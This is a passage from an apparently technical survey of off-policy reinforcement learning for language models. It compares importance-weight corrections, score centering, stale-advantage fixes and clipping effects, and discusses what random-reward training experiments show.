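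At 1,000 tokens, $T\sigma^2$ is 0.4 and 67% of the sample remains effective. At 10,000 tokens it is 4 and only 1.8% remains, so a batch of 1,024 rollouts has an effective sample size of 19. Individual tokens would not look suspicious in such a run, since nearly all per-token ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Halving $\sigma$ to 0.01 raises the effective share at 10,000 tokens to 37%.

Real tokens aren't independent. If the log-ratios within an answer tend to have the same sign, the variance of their sum grows faster than $T$, so it is better to measure that variance directly. The ESS computed from a single batch can also be too high. In the 10,000-token example, most of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ comes from answers whose log-weight is about four standard deviations above the mean. Only about one answer in 30,000 is that extreme, so a batch of 1,024 will usually contain none and have a measured ESS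 above 19.

### Token weights and answer weights

A *sequence-level* weight is the full product $w(y)$. It has no bias, but Li and Liu show that its variance can grow exponentially with length. A *token-level* weight multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio $\rho_t$ alone, which keeps the weights moderate at any length.

A token-level weight leaves the update biased because it corrects the choice of the next token but ignores that the learner might rarely have reached that point in the text, and might continue differently afterwards. Li and Liu's bound on this bias grows with the square of the answer's length. They consider the bias tolerable if the mismatch comes only from updates to the model's weights, since the algorithm can limit those. They expect it to become a problem when different kernels or changed expert routing add to the mismatch.

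Most practical methods also limit the weights in some way:

- *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) caps the weight at a constant $c$, so it becomes $\min(\rho, c)$. It underweights the tokens that the learner has come to favour most strongly.
- *Masked importance sampling* (MIS) keeps the weight inside an interval and sets it to zero outside. It loses everything those tokens could have taught. IcePop is a token-level version.
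- *CISPO* replaces a weight outside an interval with the nearest endpoint, but keeps the token's gradient. Its bias resembles that of truncation, with an additional bias from raising small weights.

The rules differ when the ratio is extreme. The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for a single token, using limits chosen for illustration.

| Rule | Ratio 5, positive advantage | Ratio 5, negative advantage | Ratio 0.3, positive advantage | Ratio 0.3, negative advantage |
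|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CISPO, 0.5 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MIS, 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PPO clipping is one-sided, so it does not limit a large ratio, such as 5, when the advantage is negative. If a numerical error caused the large ratio, the update will be too large.

Yao, Liu and colleagues introduced TIS to address the training-inference mismatch and tested it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Several RL libraries, including verl, SkyRL and OpenRLHF, have since added it. In *Ring-Zero*, Zhou (2026) reports training a trillion-parameter model with clipped importance sampling, which also limits the weights, and a correction for the training-inference ratio.

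GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) takes a different route to low variance. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

and clips it for the answer as a whole. In the 10,000-token example, the logarithm of this quantity has a standard deviation of 0.0002, so the weights of all answers are practically equal. GSPO avoids the noise of sequence-level weights mainly by giving up most of the correction.

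Huang and colleagues compared these methods at a maximum lag of 12 updates, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems. Synchronous training stayed stable, but TIS and MIS eventually collapsed, and GSPO didn't reliably prevent collapse. A version of MIS that masks answers by their geometric mean masked every answer in the batch, leaving nothing to learn from. In their wider tests, sequence-level TIS with a high cap of 8 delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods.

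### Choosing which ratios to limit

Ordinary PPO clipping has an awkward effect on stale data. It measures movement from the policy that wrote the answer, so a token can already be outside the band before the learner takes its first step on it. AReaL's modified PPO objective, from Fu and colleagues, separates the two jobs with a recent *proximal* policy:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\; \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\right)A\right).$$

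The factor in front corrects for the age of the sample, and clipping limits only how far the learner moves from the proximal policy. Neither removes the bias that comes from using token-level weights.

Some systems also split the ratio into two parts, one due to policy lag and one due to numerical differences, and correct each separately. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* notes that delayed updates and partial rollouts can make the old training-side probabilities unavailable. The two corrections can then no longer be separated, and changing the masking threshold also changes how often clipping occurs.

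M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Proxy Optimization) is designed to discard as little stale data as possible. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) observed that GRPO clips more tokens as staleness grows, and that many of them are high-entropy tokens that matter for reasoning. When they trained without clipping on data 256 updates old, the model at first learned better than with clipping and sometimes matched on-policy training, but it later collapsed. They concluded that the old data was still informative and that uncontrolled variance caused the collapse.

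M2PO therefore removes tokens until the estimated average of the squared weights, their second moment, falls below a limit. Squaring emphasises extreme weights, so removing a few tokens is usually enough. *Prosperity before Collapse*, the M2PO paper, reports that the share of clipped tokens fell from 1.22% to 0.006% under high staleness. In tests on six model sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, M2PO matched on-policy performance when trained on data at least 256 updates old. The bias should be small as long as so few tokens are removed.

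*Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region* (SAT), from Yang and colleagues, keeps PPO clipping but narrows the band for the most mismatched tokens. It finds the 90th percentile $q$ of $|d_t|$ in the batch, where $d_t$ is the log-ratio. For a token beyond $q$, it multiplies the clipping range on the side where the ratio lies by

$$\frac{1}{1+(|d_t|/q)^2}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a token with a positive advantage has a log-ratio of 0.15, or a ratio of 1.16. Ordinary clipping at 1.2 would still let the update increase the ratio. SAT multiplies the clipping range of 0.2 by 0.1, which lowers the limit to 1.02, so the token contributes no gradient. A token whose gradient would move the ratio back towards 1 keeps its full gradient.

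Yang and colleagues tested SAT on a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Combined with GSPO and the replay of expert routing, SAT averaged 35.83% on the AIME 2024 maths competition at lag 1 and 34.79% at lag 8. SAT is biased towards caution on tokens with large ratios, which aren't always the important ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rare token's ratio can be enormous even when its probability has changed little in absolute terms.

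REINFORCE Zero removes the limits altogether. After aligning the kernels, it multiplies each token's gradient by the raw ratio, without clipping or rejecting samples. Shen and colleagues report stable training for 20,000 updates and 2.40 times the training-step throughput of synchronous training with the same aligned kernels. The lag was 2 or 8 in the maths runs and 64 in the agentic ones. Because the weights are token-level, the method is still biased by outdated histories and continuations.

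A related experiment also counts against clipping. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. *AsyncOPD* (2026) found that recomputing the advantages with the current student, without clipping, worked best. Clipping helped only when the advantages were old. M2PO and the objective with a separate proximal policy did no better than recomputing without clipping. In distillation, however, the teacher can rescore any token with little compute, whereas a reward for a finished answer doesn't directly measure how the current policy would have finished it.

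### Score centering

The *score* of a token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction that makes it more likely. If the learner samples from its own policy, the average score is zero. If a slightly different policy does the sampling, the average is generally not zero, and even a reward that is the same for every answer moves the weights. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push *drift*. At each point in the text, the expected update splits into

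$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R, s)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $s$ is the score and $R$ the reward or advantage. Only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward. (*Policy drift* in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) is something else, namely the distance between the learner's and the sampler's token distributions.)

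Drift pulls the learner towards the sampler. This would be harmless if the sampler stayed fixed, but in RL the sampler keeps receiving the learner's weights. Suppose the learner gives two tokens, X and Y, equal probability, but a numerical error adds 0.405 to the sampler's logit for X, so the sampler chooses X 60% of the time. Every answer gets a reward of 1, with no baseline. With a step size of 1, the average update raises the logit of X by 0.1 and lowers that of Y by 0.1. The sampler then copies the new weights and adds its error again, so it still gives X a higher probability than the learner does. After ten rounds, the learner gives X a probability of 83%, although X earns no more reward than Y.

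Comparing answers within a group, as GRPO does, removes the drift in this example because all advantages are zero. When rewards vary, it only reduces the drift, because the advantages sum to zero over the group but not at each point in the text. The expected advantage is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

Score centering subtracts the sampler's average score:

$$\hat g_t = R\left(s_t - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right),$$

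with the sum running over all possible next tokens $v$. This cancels the drift exactly without any importance weights. The remaining bias is that the covariance still refers to the sampler's distribution, so the method suits small mismatches better than old data.

Saving the sampler's full distribution would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin instead save the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the learner's distribution. This matched exact centering in their tests, and the runs finished within 1% of the baselines' time.

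Score centering was tested by training the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths while storing the sampler's numbers in fewer and fewer bits. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. With a 4-bit KV cache, the uncorrected gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling (TIS) 51%. In the harshest setting, an 8-bit integer sampler with a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%, and no other method reached 5%.

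The ranking changed when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, and score centering combined with TIS or MIS beat score centering alone. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, also found that score centering can fail when the learner moves far from the sampler. They add a penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu)$ that keeps the learner's next-token distributions close to the sampler's. Its reference $\mu$ changes whenever the sampler gets new weights, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

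With TIS added, the regularised version had the best final score on all six agentic tasks that Bai and colleagues tried. On AppWorld, a test of using apps through code, it scored 14.3% higher than score centering with or without TIS. On the BabyAI game, it scored 9.9 times as high as the strongest baseline, which probably means the baselines learned very little there. The penalty adds its own bias because it discourages even good changes between refreshes.

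### Advantages from outdated continuations

None of the ratio methods change the advantage, which can also be stale. Suppose the old policy starts a difficult proof and makes an algebra mistake near the end. The wrong answer gives the opening a negative advantage, even though the current policy might finish the proof correctly. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *advantage staleness* in *COPC*.

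Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC), uses PPO's second network, the *critic*, to predict the final score from the text so far. The residual $\delta_j = r_j + \gamma V_{j+1} - V_j$ measures how much the outlook changes at token $j$, where $V_j$ is the prediction and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Standard PPO adds up these residuals, with less weight on distant ones. COPC also multiplies the later residuals by clipped importance ratios $\bar\rho_j$:

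$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j.$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the influence of later tokens fades. If the current policy would be unlikely to write the token with the algebra mistake, the resulting drop in estimated value counts for less. Because of the clipping, the corrected values are those of a policy somewhere between the sampler and the learner, so some bias remains.

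COPC separately masks tokens whose ratios are too extreme. Errors in the two corrections interact. If the weight is off by $\Delta$ and the advantage by $e$, the error in their product is

$$(\rho+\Delta)(A+e) - \rho A = \Delta A + \rho e + \Delta e.$$

The last term can add to the others or offset them. Hu and colleagues varied both settings at lags of 8, 12 and 16 and found that tightening one correction could help or hurt, depending on how the other was set. Tuning them one at a time can therefore miss the best combination, although a broad range of combinations did well.

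COPC beat the strongest asynchronous baseline by 2.03 percentage points on maths with tools and by 2.77 on search tasks. It stayed stable in the search runs, while most baselines collapsed late in training. The gains persisted at a lag of 64, with steps 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO. GRPO users would need to add a critic to use COPC.

### Smaller steps and different baselines

Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO (Variance Controlled Policy Optimization), uses a batch's ESS to decide how much to trust it. It starts from sequence-level TIS with a cap of 8 and scales the learning rate $\eta$:

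$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{(\text{ESS}/B)_{\text{now}}}{(\text{ESS}/B)_{\text{on-policy}}}}.$$

$B$ is the batch size. If the effective share of the batch falls from 90% in an on-policy reference step to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. VCPO calculates the ESS from the uncapped weights because capping them would hide the drop in ESS.

It also replaces the usual reward baseline with the one that minimises variance for weighted samples:

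$$b^\star = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. A rollout with a large weight and a large gradient moves the baseline towards its own reward, which shrinks its advantage and limits the noise it adds. This takes 19% more time per step and 14% more memory. Apart from the bias of the capped weights, VCPO mainly makes unreliable steps smaller.

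| Task | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous / VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous / VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% / 41.9% | 143.2 / 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% / 71.6% | 134.4 / 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% / 27.8% | 420.2 / 168.9 |

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. VCPO stayed stable up to a lag of 128, but the time savings had levelled off by lag 10. All the models were dense, so the results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models.

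A simpler option is to change only the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, set the advantage to $r - V$, with an adjustable $V$ and no importance weights. If half the answers succeed, a $V$ of 0.5 gives successes an advantage of +0.5 and failures −0.5, whereas a $V$ of 0.3 gives +0.7 and −0.3. They prove that the policy improves when $V$ is at most the expected reward, and their experiments with simple choice problems and language models supported using a lower baseline on off-policy data. A plausible reason is that the current policy may no longer make the old policy's mistakes but can still learn from its successes.

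### GRPO as an off-policy method

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why group-relative REINFORCE can work off-policy without importance weights. They derive the update without assuming where the answers came from. Group-relative REINFORCE here means GRPO without clipping, the importance ratio or division by the standard deviation.

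They begin with a learner that wants a higher reward but pays a price $\tau$ for moving away from its current policy $\pi_{\text{now}}$, as measured by KL divergence. The best policy for this goal multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. It follows that for any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$r_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

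This condition applies to every pair of answers, no matter who wrote them. One can therefore take any group of answers, penalise the squared difference between the two sides for each pair, and make one gradient step from the current policy. The step turns out to be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

which is the group-relative update for $K$ answers with average reward $\bar r$.

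The derivation justifies training on old data, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy converges on the best answer. In the example with answers A, B and C, if the sampler keeps its original probabilities forever and the updates have no importance weights, the average update to each logit never changes. The logit of B keeps growing 18 times as fast as that of C, so the learner converges on B, the second-best answer. With exact importance weights, the average update to C's logit would grow with C's probability, and the learner would eventually converge on C.

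Yao and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each policy change and choosing the training data deliberately. In their experiments, clipping mattered much more than the importance ratio, and the clipping range could often be widened far beyond the usual values. They also reinterpret Asymmetric REINFORCE, noting that lowering the baseline by an amount $c$ adds $c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for every sampled answer, good or bad. This term trains the learner to imitate the sampler, which keeps it close to the data.

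An experiment by Marek and Ryabinin illustrates how this imitation can help or harm training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with slightly altered sampler weights. On a fixed set of old answers, training was stable only if successes counted +1 and failures 0, the most extreme weighting toward successes. The same rewards were the least stable choice when the sampler kept receiving the learner's weights. A low baseline therefore suits stored data better than it suits a run with frequent weight updates and a large numerical mismatch.

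### What causes the collapse?

Researchers disagree about why off-policy runs fail. Huang and colleagues blame the variance of the weights. In their failed runs, the ESS collapsed shortly before the KL divergence from the sampler rose sharply and accuracy fell. This order fits their account but isn't conclusive, because the ESS falls whenever the learner and sampler move apart, whatever the reason. The success of VCPO isn't conclusive either, because smaller steps reduce noise but also slow drift and every other kind of divergence.

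Marek and Ryabinin's experiments give better evidence that variance can't be the only cause of collapse. An uncorrected policy gradient has no importance weights to add noise, yet it collapsed with the 4-bit cache. In another test, a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights created a mismatch without any lag. TIS trained stably with the smallest offset but collapsed after about 180 steps with the middle one and about 40 with the largest. With the largest offset, only runs that used score centering, alone or combined with another method, avoided collapse. These results strongly support drift as the cause of collapse in runs with a persistent numerical bias.

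Drift explains less when the main problem is stale samples. PPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, worked with weights that were 64 steps old but failed with the 8-bit integer sampler and the random offset. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to clipping, which suits probability ratios caused by policy changes but not those caused by numerical error. They used severe mismatches and short answers to see failures quickly, assuming that milder mismatches do the same damage over longer runs.

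Several results suggest that numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can itself harm training. In vLLM's on-policy run, the model needed fewer steps and reached a higher reward when the two agreed bit for bit. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports that training failed to converge because the sampler used 16-bit numbers and the trainer used 32-bit ones. The long REINFORCE Zero run shows that training can work with unclipped weights when the kernels are aligned. However, in Huang and colleagues' tests at lag 12, switching to a more precise 16-bit format only delayed collapse.

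REINFORCE Zero and VCPO also use different weights, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to. REINFORCE Zero uses one ratio per token, whereas VCPO multiplies the ratios over the whole answer. A finding that sequence-level weights become too noisy is only weak evidence that token-level weights do too.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the numerical mismatch interacts with the optimisation rather than adding constant noise, and that importance sampling may fail in long runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with one update per batch, so there was no lag. The mismatch grew with a constant learning rate, but making the updates smaller around step 3,000 suppressed it. The software was the same in both cases, so the size of the rounding effects must depend on the values the weights have reached in training.

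Together, these experiments suggest that the problem is drift when the sampler has a persistent bias and frequently gets new model weights, variance when long answers have sequence-level importance weights, and outdated histories and advantages when the lag is large. A decisive test would vary kernel alignment, lag and the type of importance weight separately in the same run, but none of these studies does that.

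### Choosing a correction

The simplest step is to avoid unnecessary lag. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* recommends starting with a queue that allows about one step of lag and increasing it only if training has to wait for generation. The next step is to run the zero-lag check and measure the variance of the summed log-ratio over whole answers. If the variance is well below 1, sequence-level weights are usable. If it is 3 or more, the effective sample size under the log-normal formula is less than 5% of the actual size, and token-level weights are the better choice.

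The following starting points are a judgement based on separate experiments, since no study has compared all the methods under the same conditions.

| Situation | Starting point | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no lag, clear numerical mismatch | Aligned kernels; score centering if they are too slow or unavailable | Small errors that build up over thousands of updates |
| Lag up to about 8, short answers, small mismatch | Token-level TIS or ordinary clipping | A growing share of clipped tokens |
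| Lag around 10, long answers | Token-level TIS with score centering, and a learning rate that falls with the ESS | A few rollouts that dominate the update |
| Lag of 64 or more, agents with many steps | Aligned kernels and token-level weights, plus a KL penalty towards the sampler; corrected advantages if there is a critic | Rewards that reflect outdated continuations |
| Fixed set of old answers | Lower baseline and small policy changes | Convergence on a common answer that isn't the best |

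The numerical check matters most for mixture-of-experts models because of their routing. Changing the clipping range affects both stability and which behaviours can become more likely.

A falling ESS is the most useful early warning, provided one calculates it before capping the weights. Other signs are spikes in the tail of $|d_t|$, a rising KL divergence from the sampler and a jump in gradient size. In a lag-8 run by Yang and colleagues, the average mismatch spiked above 0.03 and the KL measure above 0.0028, while both stayed in a narrow band at lag 1. These values depend on the model and software, so a departure from the run's own early range is a better alarm than a fixed threshold. The share of masked tokens or answers should also be plotted, because a run that masks everything learns nothing even though it looks stable.

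A run with good scores can still collapse later. The lag-8 run peaked at about 0.34 on its evaluation, above the roughly 0.30 of the lag-1 run, before it fell to 0.14 by step 449. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed clipping. Anyone comparing corrections should therefore train well past the point where the fastest method takes the lead, and keep checkpoints from before the warning signs appear.

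## Does clipping favour behaviours the model already prefers?

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change, and the limit is proportional to that probability. Some researchers suspect that this steers training towards behaviour the model already shows, regardless of the reward.

### How a proportional limit could favour common tokens

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the standard example. With a clip width of 0.2, updates stop raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.90 would have a limit of 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops updates from raising it. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.833.

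The limit applies to one round of sampling, because the next round starts from the new probabilities. If each round raised the token's probability exactly to the limit, it would take 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5. The model would also have to sample the token in each of those rounds.

Clipping can introduce this bias only when the learner and sampler assign different probabilities to the same tokens, because of batch reuse, stale rollouts or numerical mismatch. *DAPO* reports 16 updates per round of sampling, which gave clipping many chances to act. The tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This fits the suspected bias, but rare tokens would reach any limit on the ratio sooner. If a token's logit rises by 0.19 and the others stay fixed, a token with probability 0.02 becomes 20% more likely, while one with probability 0.85 becomes less than 3% more likely.

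### Random rewards that raise test scores

Training with random rewards can isolate such a bias. If a coin toss decides each reward, the rewards carry no information about which answers are better, so any consistent change in the model's behaviour must have another cause.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

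| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers still carries some information, because many of the wrong labels were close to the right ones, whereas the coin-toss reward carries none. Random rewards also worked when the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds.

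Much of the gain seems to come from a method the model already used. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer by announcing a Python solution, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%, which suggests that writing code helps the model answer correctly.

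Two other results make the gain less impressive. When Shao and colleagues added meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8%, almost as high as after random-reward training. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

When Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, the effect mostly failed to carry over to other model families. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one, but Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21.0% of the time with code, compared with 40.0% without, so amplifying its most common method would not help it.

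### Is clipping the cause?

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the source of the random-reward gains. With a coin toss, the expected advantage of every rollout is zero, so the average update without clipping is also zero. Clipping upsets this balance, because it removes positive advantages above the band and negative ones below it. For a token with importance ratio $\rho$, the average update becomes

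$$m\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} \nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{inside the band},\\ -\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size.

This pulls the policy back towards the sampler's. It pushes a token with probability 0.02 under the sampler down once its probability exceeds 0.024, and up once it falls below 0.016. A token at 0.85 can only be pushed up, because its upper limit would be 1.02. That push begins only when its probability falls to 0.68, which takes a drop of about 1 in its logit, whereas the rare token reaches its upper limit after a rise of just 0.19. The formula therefore suggests that clipping mainly holds rare tokens down and seldom lifts common ones.

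To test the idea, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways. One removed it from the loss, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each round of sampling had only one update. Without clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average. The average token probability, which had risen with clipping, stayed about the same without it. However, the runs with one update per round also made only one-eighth as many updates, which might explain why they changed so little. The runs that removed clipping from the loss avoided this problem, but their results varied widely, and some reached high accuracy.

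Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards and nearly the same settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They then tried narrower clipping bands of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed, but the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy regardless of the width.

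It's unclear why the two groups got such different results. Chen and colleagues write that the prompt in the earlier experiments left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction in their default prompt.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the correction from upper clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and from this they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

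This conclusion doesn't follow from the sizes alone. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages out, while a bias from clipping can accumulate. If the correction always pointed the same way, it would match the noise after about 17² = 289 rollouts, fewer than the 1,024 in one of Shao and colleagues' sampling rounds. The real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows, or may partly cancel out. The runs that improved without clipping are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the bound is.

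### What clipping does to entropy

Chen and colleagues find that clipping has a consistent effect on entropy. Their theory predicts that random rewards without clipping make an already lopsided policy more even. With two options, entropy rises on average if one has a probability above 82.4% and falls otherwise. They estimated how lopsided the Qwen model's answers were on 500 training questions, and the theory predicted rising entropy for 358 of them.

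In the experiments, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, which agrees with the rising token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw with clipping. But accuracy could improve in either case, and a more deterministic policy was not necessarily more accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model with clipping on harder AIME problems, entropy fell while accuracy fluctuated.

Clipping also helped keep training stable in these tests. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

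Chen and colleagues instead explain the gains by the model's strength. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total advantage, before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 with 8 correct rollouts and 1.75 with 14. Strong models should therefore suffer less from random rewards. The distilled Llama model did improve, also with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much.

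However, this loss exactly equals the total advantage that the correct rollouts would have received from true rewards, so on average their advantage is zero, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

### Random rewards as a probe of the starting model

Mao and colleagues use random-reward training to find out what a model is ready to learn. They define *reachability* as the performance a model can reach with further training from a given starting point, using a given method and budget. Current accuracy can predict reachability poorly. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, but after training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

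OLMo-2 went through three stages during training in how it responded to RL. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was *dormant*, and correct and random rewards each added about half a point on average. At the end of pretraining it was *receptive*, gaining an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Shortly into the next phase, which used more task-focused data, it became *autodidactic*, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

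The probe gives noisy results. Four of the eight runs in that last test reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. A failed random-reward run is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing. Mao and colleagues also concede that when a run succeeds, the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

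Their results bear on both other explanations for random-reward gains. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to it, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates a switch from reasoning to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. Contamination may well inflate Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but it can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems. The other explanation is Chen and colleagues' account based on model strength. In Mao and colleagues' paired experiment, two checkpoints gained very different amounts from identical rollouts and rewards, so the accuracy of the rollouts can't fully explain the gains either.

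### Which claims survive

Random rewards can raise scores in Qwen and other models, but the effect depends heavily on the starting model and the seed. There is also good evidence that such training brings out abilities the model already has, though nobody has established how.

Compatible results from two groups suggest that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. The claim that clipping causes the gains has weaker support, because both groups saw unclipped runs improve. Clipping may still make some gains more consistent.

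None of this measures how much clipping favours existing behaviour when the reward is informative, as it is in most real runs. An informative reward consistently reinforces good answers, which could easily outweigh the bias. In that case, the more relevant concern is that clipping slows the rise in probability of good answers that are initially rare.

### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* addresses this with Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clip width from 0.20 to 0.28. The lower width stays at 0.20, because widening it would let updates push rare tokens towards zero. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one round, and would need 16 rounds instead of 22 to reach 0.5.

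Entropy stayed higher with this change, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 36% to 38%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so this two-point gain might have been different if they had added them in another order. All the techniques together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. The same limits were still in use in May 2026, for example in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

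Raising the limit costs almost nothing to try, but it allows larger policy changes and so gives up some stability.

### Rare correct answers can lose out without clipping

A bias towards likely answers can also arise when clipping is inactive. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 2024 DeepSeek model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model made 32 attempts per theorem, and the standard run took one update per batch, so clipping was inactive.

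He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the original model, then compared those probabilities with the ones after training. Training often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. They call this *rank bias*. Training clearly improved pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but with 512 attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

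He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the bias, since the objective gives likely answers no advantage. Frequency may also contribute, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. A common proof, or one much like it, appears many times in a batch and is reinforced each time, while a rare proof may appear only once.

Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, gives likely correct answers a little less:

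$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G - \operatorname{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right).$$

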